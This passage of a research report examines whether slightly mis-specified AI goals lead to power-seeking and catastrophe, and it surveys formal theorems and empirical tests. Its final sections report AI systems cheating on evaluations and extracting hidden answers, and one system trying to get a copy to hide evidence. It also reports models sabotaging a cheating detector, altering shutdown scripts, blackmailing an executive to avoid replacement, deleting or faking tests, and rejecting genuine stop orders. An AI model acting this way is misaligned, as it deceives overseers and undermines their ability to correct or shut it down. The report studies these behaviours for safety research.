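Marklund and colleagues prove that a useful level of optimization pressure exists, but a designer can't use their theorem to find it, and the gain over ordinary behaviour could be tiny. People would need to measure true value independently, at least occasionally, to know when they had passed the best level.

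### Errors that are occasionally enormous

In that example, someone deliberately placed the error on the worst plan. Errors might instead be unrelated to how good a plan is. Thomas Kwa and colleagues studied such errors in 2024 and distinguished them by how often very large ones occur. Cross and colleagues credit Kwa's group with finding conditions under which a catastrophic form of Goodhart's law is likely when developers train a system on human feedback.

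A simple example, made up for this report, shows why the size of the rare errors matters. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same bell curve, the best-scoring plan out of 100 has a true value of about 1.8 on average, and the best-scoring plan out of a million has a true value of about 3.4. On average, half of the winning plan's score is error, but a harder search still finds better plans.

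Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. One plan in ten has an error above 10, one in a hundred above 100, and so on without end. The winner among a million plans will typically have an error around a million. Its true value has almost no influence on whether it wins, so that value is about 0 on average, the same as for a plan picked at random.

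The errors in this example don't favour harmful plans, so at worst the system picks a plan at random. If it is choosing among plans that a competent person might have suggested, a random one is probably fine. Carlsmith's version of the fragility argument requires the system to choose among all possible arrangements of matter, and to make an error large enough to outweigh everything it got right.

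### Which small errors are mild and which are ruinous

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, points out that small changes usually have small effects. If human values were like a smooth bowl, with the best state at the bottom and a penalty that grew with distance from it, slightly reshaping the bowl would move the lowest point only slightly. But putting a minus sign in front of the whole description of those values is also a tiny change, and it makes the system seek the worst state. In the recommender example, the minus sign would take utility from 20 to $-20$ if the attributes could go that low.

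A simple guarantee separates the two cases. Suppose the system's values never differ from people's by more than $\epsilon$ in any state it could bring about. Let $f$ be the human value, $g$ the system's value, $x$ the state people would like best and $y$ the one the system chooses. Then

$$f(y) \ge g(y) - \epsilon \ge g(x) - \epsilon \ge f(x) - 2\epsilon.$$

People can lose at most $2\epsilon$, however capable the system is. If the railway agent's values were within 0.05 of the human ones in all four settings, it would always send both trains straight on.

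The guarantee depends on the largest error among all the states the system could reach, not the average error. A slightly wrong weight is usually mild because it causes only a small error in every state. An omission can look just as small. In the steep world, leaving out two attributes changes the value of the best state by only about 0.01, which a test under ordinary conditions would barely detect, but the error is 297 when those attributes reach a floor of $-5$. The thin spike and the heavy tail are also errors that people would seldom encounter but a hard search would find. The agent in the three-state loop makes a modest error at a single state, but the error adds up to a large one because the agent stays there forever.

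Small errors in a system's goals therefore have small effects if they are small across everything the system can do. The argument in *Value is Fragile* is stronger for errors that are small only within the range people have tested, and a more capable system can do a wider range of things. *Formalizing the fragility of values* predicts that a significant share of the approximate values AI systems would acquire would be catastrophic under plausible optimisation and that a significant share would turn out well, but none of the theorems gives the proportions.

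## Whether almost any goal leads to seeking power

The models of slightly wrong goals start with a system that is already free to reshape the world. Step 3 of the argument is meant to explain why a system would seek that freedom whatever its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this informally by listing things that help with almost any goal. Other researchers have since tried to prove a version of the claim, and philosophers disagree about what the theorems show.

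### Usefulness, pursuit and takeover

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help with many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition moves from usefulness to pursuit with the single word "implying", and the argument for catastrophe needs the claim about takeover as well.

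Something can be useful without being worth pursuing, depending on what one would have to give up for it, the risks and the alternatives. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might well fail.

An invented example shows how the three claims can differ. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of proving a theorem by a Friday deadline. Ten times as many computers would raise that to 95%, so more computers would be useful. But if trying to get them has a 20% chance of alarming someone into cancelling the project, the attempt lowers the system's chance of proving the theorem to 76%, and it does better with the computers it has. If it can instead rent the extra computers without any risk, it does so, and its chance rises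 to 95%. Suppose controlling every computer on Earth would then add only one more percentage point, and a failed attempt to seize them would end the project. The system should try only if the chance of failure is less than about 1%. A system that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, with no deadline, would have much more to gain from controlling them.

Some people reply to Gallow that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligent system. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the system's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. He is right about downsides such as lost time or harm to other people. But the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the system wants, and a more capable system would presumably fail less often.

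Thorstad also doubts that AI systems that pursue power would go as far as taking over. He points out that most people pursue money to some degree, but hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. He thinks most people find that prospect unappealing, whether or not they could succeed. To argue that AI systems would attempt a takeover, someone has to show that they would care so little about the consequences that they would find it acceptable to disempower everyone for the sake of their goals.

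In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions an earlier part of the argument. He reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Together, they imply that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act this way. Sharadin accepts the first premise, but says that the second depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts of promotion based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither supports the second premise.

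Even if resources are useful to have, whether acting to acquire them promotes a goal depends on what the AI system would otherwise have done. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it sets out to buy the café than if it does nothing, but less likely than if it walks in and orders.

Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used the same kind of reasoning to reach much happier conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, people have limited abilities and will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. This may not reassure us about a superintelligent system, which might not need anyone's help.

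### What Turner and colleagues proved

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. They apply to a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each action takes the agent to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, its reward. A reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a $\gamma$ close to 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible over time, after this discounting.

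In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a junction. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after each visit. Its third option is to shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave.

Turner and colleagues keep the map fixed and ask how well the agent could do under many different reward functions. They define the power of a state $s$ as

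$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards if the reward function were $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, the power is 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58 if the agent is very patient.

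These averages depend on which reward functions we include. If a system gets reward only for being shut down, shutting down is best. Turner and colleagues therefore give "most reward functions" a precise meaning. They take any reward function, consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many of the reshuffled versions make each action the better one.

Suppose an agent can reach either of two states if it stays on, and a third if it shuts down. The states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Shutting down earns the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is better in the other four.

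The general proof works by pairing up reward functions. If the larger room contains a copy of the smaller one, we can swap the rewards of the smaller room's states with those of their counterparts. This turns each reward function that favours the smaller room into a different one that favours the larger room, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger room as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues use this to prove that, for most reward functions, a state whose options include a copy of another state's options has at least as much power as that other state. Under some further conditions on the map, going to the larger room is also optimal for most reward functions.

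Exact copies are hard to find in realistic maps, but a more widely applicable theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one state where it could stay forever. It can pass through most of these states and move on, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghosts can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, while a player about to be caught can reach only the "game over" screen. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

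A simple count, which is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper, shows how strong this tendency can be. Suppose staying on leads to a choice of $n$ possible end states and shutdown leads to one, and the rewards of all $n+1$ are independent random draws from the same range. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

of cases. That is 25% when $n$ is 3 and 1% when $n$ is 99.

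The count assumes that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Turner and colleagues note that an agent with $\gamma = 0$, which looks only one step ahead, does not prefer the larger room, because it does not care what options it will have later. This fits Grace's point that a system with short-term goals has much less reason to gather resources.

The count also doesn't show how much an agent would risk for more options. If each option's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best of $n$ options is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. With 99 options, the agent can typically get 0.99, so even an unlimited choice would add only about 0.01. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should gamble only when it is about 99% sure of success. An agent that nearly always prefers more options may therefore be unwilling to fight for them. But if rewards have no ceiling, and ten times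 as many options typically include one worth ten times as much, even a one in five chance of getting them is worth the risk.

Turner and colleagues show that even in their model, seeking more power isn't always the best choice. In one example, an action leads to a place with a power of 3/4 and another to a place with a power of 2/3. The more powerful place gives access to every long-run outcome that the other does, plus an extra one. Yet for two thirds of random reward functions, going to the less powerful place is better. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

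### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad's first objection is that these theorems support the wrong step of the argument. They suggest that many systems would avoid being shut down. If we already have reason to think that a system is trying to disempower humanity, this is a reply to people who say we could simply switch it off. But the theorems don't show that a system would try to disempower humanity in the first place.

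Thorstad considers two ways of closing the gap. One is to argue that a system can best keep its options open by taking as many resources as possible, including those that humans might use to limit it. He replies, drawing on Gallow, that getting rid of humans could also close off options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. And even if a system prefers to keep its options open, that preference may not be strong enough for it to cause a catastrophe.

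The theorems are about power, which in Turner's sense means being in a good position to achieve a range of goals. A system could seek power to benefit humanity or save the whales. Whether it would harm people depends on its goals and what it would do to achieve them, and the definition specifies neither.

A defender can say that avoiding shutdown is dangerous enough by itself. A system trying to stay on has a reason to disempower people who are determined to switch it off, if taking away their ability to do so is the only reliable way to stop them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if systems saw full disempowerment as necessary for avoiding shutdown. But a system might have easier ways to survive, such as hiding a copy of itself or being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. The theorems don't compare these strategies, because in the main example the agent chooses whether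 to shut down and nobody is trying to stop it from staying on.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that the counting argument can also favour harmless behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. In each state, the agent does something harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. It can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

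In the simple count, if Dreamland has $m$ states and there are $n$ end states outside it, Dreamland contains the best one in

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

of cases. With 99 end states outside and 9,900 inside, the agent goes to Dreamland 99% of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with an awkward choice. If they accept that agents would go to Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If they say a sophisticated agent would notice that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, they can no longer argue from the number of states. Most goals came out against shutdown only because the map showed it as one state, and someone could have drawn it as thousands.

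The natural reply is to count only the differences that the system cares about. If it values all the Dreamland states equally, they should share one draw, and the system goes there in only 1 of $n+1$ cases. But the same rule applies outside Dreamland. If the 99 outside states fall into four groups, and the system doesn't care which state in a group it gets, shutdown is best in one case out of five instead of one in a hundred. So the result depends on how many of the available differences matter to the system.

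Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relies on the premise that gaining power greatly widens the range of real outcomes open to an agent. This is plausible for goals that concern the outside world. For a system whose goal is to make paperclips, all ways of counting sheep are equally good, but a million paperclips are much better than a thousand. However, this reply assumes something about the system's goals, and the counting argument was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption.

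Dreamland is also less of a solution in practice than in the model, where nothing can interrupt an agent once it gets there. A real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and someone can unplug it. If the system values counting sheep for as long as possible, it has a reason to protect its power supply, so the original worry still applies.

### From all possible goals to the ones that training produces

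Thorstad's third objection is that the reshuffled versions of an agent's goals have little to do with how the agent behaves. An agent acts on the values it has, so one that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most reshuffled versions of its values would make it stay on.

Thorstad supposes that the theorem is about luck. On this reading, a system that wants to shut down could easily have turned out differently, so developers who train many systems should expect many to resist shutdown. He tests this on his own values. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at $1$, or rob her, which he values at $-100$. If we add blackmail at $-150$ and murder at $-500$, then three quarters of the ways of reshuffling his values would have him commit a crime. But his values came from his upbringing and moral understanding, not from a random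 draw, and adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some reshuffled reward functions may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

This disagreement depends on whether the system learns a general rule against harmful end states or only a high value for shutdown. In another invented example, training reliably gives shutdown a value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the system's values for the other end states are still random. With three other end states, shutdown is best 73% of the time. With 99, it is best only about three times in 100,000, because at least one of the others will almost certainly score above 0.9 by chance. In this case, adding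 more bad options makes a bad choice more likely. But if the system has learned a general rule that keeps every harmful end state below 0.9, it will prefer shutdown to all of them, however many there are.

Thorstad thinks moral learning works more like the general rule. The counting argument is therefore strongest for a system that makes many unrelated mistakes about what is valuable, and weakest for one that has learned a few broad principles well.

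Turner's original theorems are also limited to optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the results to "retargetable" decision-makers. Roughly, these are systems that someone can redirect from one outcome to many others by changing their settings, as one might give the same planning program a new destination. They show that any decision-making method that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable in this sense.

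The simple count helps explain why optimality isn't essential. A system might start with an equal chance of reaching each of $n+1$ end states, one of which is shutdown, and then shift probability towards those that score well. Averaged over every reshuffling of the scores, it shuts down in 1 of $n+1$ cases, however strong the shift is. A system that picked an end state at random would do the same. The tendency is therefore quite robust, but this also means that it comes from the number of outcomes on each side and needn't reflect any skill at seeking power.

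The extension doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about training, because it still counts possible settings, not the ones developers would choose. Turner's thesis also predicts only that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function used in training. If training leaves a system with habits or goals that merely accompanied high rewards, the prediction doesn't directly apply, though the system may seek power for other reasons.

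Carlsmith relies less on counting. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he suggests that sufficiently intelligent and strategic agents that plan in the right way will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. He applies this to systems that are already misbehaving because their objectives are faulty, so he doesn't need to assume that goals are chosen at random. But he says that these incentives exist other things being equal, and Thorstad objects that other things often aren't equal for an agent that also cares about other people.

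### What a random agent would do

Gallow starts by granting the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational. Her desires assign a score to every way the world could turn out, and she chooses the act with the highest expected score. If she has $n$ acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as a convergent means when she has more than a $1/n$ chance of choosing it. This is a weak requirement, since she might still be unlikely to choose that act.

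Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop and improve her own mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Gallow accepts that examples like this don't refute instrumental convergence, which concerns what is likely. So he considers desires chosen at random, and finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, keep her present desires and choose acts that give her more choices later.

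A small example also shows Sia's tendency to avoid chance, though again it is only an illustration. Suppose she has three possible acts. Two lead to definite outcomes, and the third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If her values for all four outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1, she chooses the coin toss about 29% of the time, rather than a third of the time. This is because the coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number is.

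Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He distinguishes Sia's preference for later choices from a preference for power, though the two may coincide in some decisions. More options can also be a disadvantage, because it takes effort to choose among them and other agents may resent whoever has them. He argues that even though power might well be useful, we can't infer that random agents would usually pursue it. He concludes that the tendencies he does find at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome, and he calls for less speculation and more empirical work. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a language model at successive stages of its training. They agree that criticisms like Gallow's change what the evidence has to show, but they don't think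 the safety concern goes away.

Gallow's result about later choices is limited because it may matter more in some decisions than in others. He says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions a system could face, so he has to specify them himself. If superintelligent systems often faced choices in which keeping options open meant taking control from people, even a modest tendency to keep them open could be dangerous.

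### Whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goal

Gallow agrees with Bostrom that random agents would tend to preserve their desires. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require this. An agent is instrumentally rational when it takes suitable means to the goals it has at the time, so abandoning or changing a goal isn't in itself instrumentally irrational. Once Omohundro's chess robot has come to care about draughts instead, it no longer has the goal of winning at chess, so it isn't neglecting that goal when it stops playing chess.

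The argument seems most convincing when an agent simply drops a goal. Its implications are less clear when the agent learns of the change in advance, because it then still has its old goal and a reason to protect it.

A critic quoted in Southan's online post about the paper objects that AI systems may have preferences that protect themselves. Such a system would try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big],$$

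where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_{t_0}$ is what the system values now. It judges every future state by its present values, including states in which it would have different ones. The critic thinks developers are likely to build systems like this, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. If $V_{t_0}$ is slightly wrong, the system has a reason to resist having it corrected.

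This reply defends goal preservation with a claim about what kind of preferences AI systems will have. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, rationality alone wouldn't make a system resist correction, and designers might be able to build one whose goals concern only what it is asked to do at the time. The designers would still have to do this without making the system much less useful.

### Wider options and absolute power

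*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most general treatment. Turner's theorems assume that an agent collects rewards as it moves around a map. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which a series of choices and chance events leads to a final outcome, and the agent can rank the outcomes in any way. He describes each position in the tree by the lotteries available there, meaning the different ways the agent could distribute probability across the outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

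Like Gallow, he considers an agent with random goals, but his only assumptions about how they are drawn are that reshuffling values among the outcomes doesn't change how likely those values are, that no set of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent cares about something. He then compares four ways in which position A might offer a wider range than position B.

| How A compares with B | Chance that a random agent chooses A |
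|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More than half |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Practically certain |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half |
| A extends B's range in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | More than half |

Survival usually fits the first row. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. A surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore it. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power come close to the second row, because they help with nearly any goal. An agent with random goals will also accept some risk, perhaps only a tiny one, to reach a position that extends its range in every direction.

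Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit these descriptions exactly, because nearly every action closes off some possibility that another would have left open. He also proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could reliably predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one scores 1 in the first position and about 0.92 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome scores about 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so it prefers the second. Neither position is simply more powerful, and we need to know something about an agent's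 goals to predict which one it will choose.

This problem largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can be in no better position, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A superintelligent system with a good chance of getting such power would therefore be tempted to try under most possible goals, unless it already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope for anything like absolute power and trying to gain more was very risky, instrumental convergence might be of little use in predicting what AI systems would do.

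Tarsney's result strengthens the claim that AI systems would pursue power, in the case that matters most to the argument for catastrophe. It also narrows the gap between that claim and the claim that they would take over, but doesn't close it, because one agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power is likely to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to others to work out when a system that seeks power would also try to disempower people.

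A system might also dislike seeking power in itself, just as Thorstad dislikes robbing people. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about a system's preferences, it is natural to suppose that it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. He adds that we don't need a precise probability, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent system would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to random, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of them. So he hasn't ruled out that their values will make them reluctant to seek power, or will be good enough that their having it would be harmless.

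## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The best evidence about the goals that training produces comes from tests of existing systems. These tests bear on two parts of the argument: whether a trained system keeps pursuing a proxy when doing so no longer achieves what its developers intended, and whether a system gathers resources or protects itself when nobody has asked it to.

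### Optimising a learned score

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a language model's performance on a true objective changes as the model is optimised harder for a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its output, then optimised the language model's answers for the smaller models' scores.

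They expressed the optimisation pressure as a distance $d$ between the model's original answers and its optimised ones, using the square root of a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the change in true score fitted

$$d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

When they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, it fitted

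$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps improving. The gain falls back to zero at twice the distance of the peak on the first curve, and at about 2.7 times that distance on the second.

The earlier example of 1,000 plans had the same pattern, but its disaster was put in by hand, while these errors came from ordinary training. Larger reward models did better, which supports the expectation that improved training will shrink the problem. Later researchers found a similar peak in methods that don't use a separate reward model, and others reduced the decline by combining several reward models and relying on the more cautious scores.

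The first method applied modest pressure. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4, and keeping the best of a million only raises it to about 3.6. The experiment is good evidence that a learned proxy fails under pressure. But the worst the model could do was write a bad answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the failure would do if the system could act in the world.

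### Cheating on tests

Modern language models take actions, at least on computers, and many of them cheat. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that, to measure this, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task it can complete half the time.

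METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test set, and on one task it extracted hidden code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The model's evaluation result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

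| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It normally uses the first method, which counts cheating as failure, but that doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

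Thorstad expected errors like these to become rarer as systems improved. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are limited evidence against a steady decline, because METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. Thorstad is still right that taking the answers to a programming test is a long way from disempowering humanity, though people dispute how far apart the two are.

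METR was partly reassured because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported other misconduct of its own accord. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore says it might worry more if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

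If bad behaviour in tests is a warning and good behaviour might be one too, no test result could count in favour of safety. METR's solution is to look at how developers obtained the good behaviour, for example whether they trained a model on its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions. An outsider needs deep access to a company's systems to check this. METR had less access than that in June, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

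### Whether cheating spreads, and whether errors add up

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on other tests of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the program about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks.

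The same study found that stating in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. A plausible explanation is that a model learns something general about how it should behave when it is rewarded for breaking rules, but not when it is rewarded for a permitted shortcut.

A fault in a handful of coding tasks affected conduct that had nothing to do with code, which people who think a small error is enough for catastrophe can cite as evidence. The mechanism differs from the one in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, where a mind without boredom ruins the future by correctly optimising for an incomplete goal. Anthropic's model instead picked up a range of bad habits by generalising from cheating. The remedy gives some support to people who expect developers to catch and correct errors, but it depends on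 developers knowing about the cheating. Because the researchers gave the model descriptions of cheats, the study is stronger evidence of what can happen after a model learns to cheat than of how often models learn to do so.

People who argue that a small deviation could be catastrophic usually assume that an AI system's errors all push in the same direction. Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested this in 2026 by splitting a model's errors into a systematic part, where it gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, and a random part, where its answers vary. They call a model incoherent when its answers vary in this way. They found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. The researchers suggest that failures of advanced AI might resemble industrial accidents more than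 the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is a problem for the view that current models are maximisers. A system that can't stick to one plan is unlikely to carry out a long takeover. But even when a large share of a model's errors is random, the systematic part can still be large in absolute terms, or harmful. When many copies of a model share their work, the random errors also tend to cancel out, leaving the systematic ones. The single-model experiments don't cover that case, which turned out to be important in July 2026.

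### Tests of self-preservation and power-seeking

In one of the best-known tests of instrumental goals in 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models altered the shutdown program so that they could continue. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs even when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, and much more often when they did not.

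Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models threatened to expose him in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, did so in 96% of runs in one version of the scenario.

Critics objected that the prompts steered the models towards this behaviour. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model stopped resisting once they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They interpreted the earlier resistance as an attempt to follow two conflicting instructions. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered under clearer instructions. The email scenario has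 a different problem, because the inbox contained little of relevance except the threat and the means of blackmail. A model trained on many stories might resort to blackmail simply because it is the obvious way to continue this one.

These tests show that a model can reason from "I will be switched off" to "I should prevent that", and that it sometimes acts on that conclusion. They don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary work.

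*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for power-seeking by giving them the work of a system administrator. Each model ran commands on a simulated computer and worked through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. The tasks never required a model to seek power, but doing so could look useful. For instance, a model that had to set up secure logins could also leave itself a private way back in.

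In some runs, Azarm and colleagues' instructions told the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some, the instructions told it that they would review its work for shortcuts. They tested all four combinations of these two warnings, including neither, and ran every model ten times in each, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Another language model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model was above 1.6%. Gemini's rate may be too high, because the model often started on tasks further down the list without being asked, apparently from confusion about what it was supposed to do. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 1% of tasks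 when the threat appeared alone and 2% when there was neither a threat nor a warning about shortcuts.

Six of the seven models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher for cheating than for power-seeking. GPT-5.2 failed for 15 turns to configure a server, then deleted the test. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it made a fake one that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The models were much more prone to satisfy the proxy than to gather power, as people who distinguish ordinary misalignment from the catastrophic kind would expect.

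The low rates are reassuring only to the extent that the judge could detect misbehavior. To test this, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it can detect obvious cases, but it might miss an agent that quietly kept a little more access than it needed. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had passed and assumed the rest were harmless.

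Grok 4 Fast attempted 400 tasks with no confirmed case. If the tasks are independent, this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or about 7,500 cases per million tasks.

Azarm and colleagues also sent the model a security alert in the middle of a run, telling it to abandon its work and including a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, in one case asking for a signed message that the setup could not provide. The researchers left these responses out of the power-seeking scores.

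This can be defended as good security practice, since people do send AI systems forged instructions, and neither model seems to have been trying to survive. But the motive matters less to someone who relies on an off switch. Neth showed that a machine has reason to ignore people if it thinks their signals are misleading often enough, and both models appear to have judged a genuine order to stop to be misleading.

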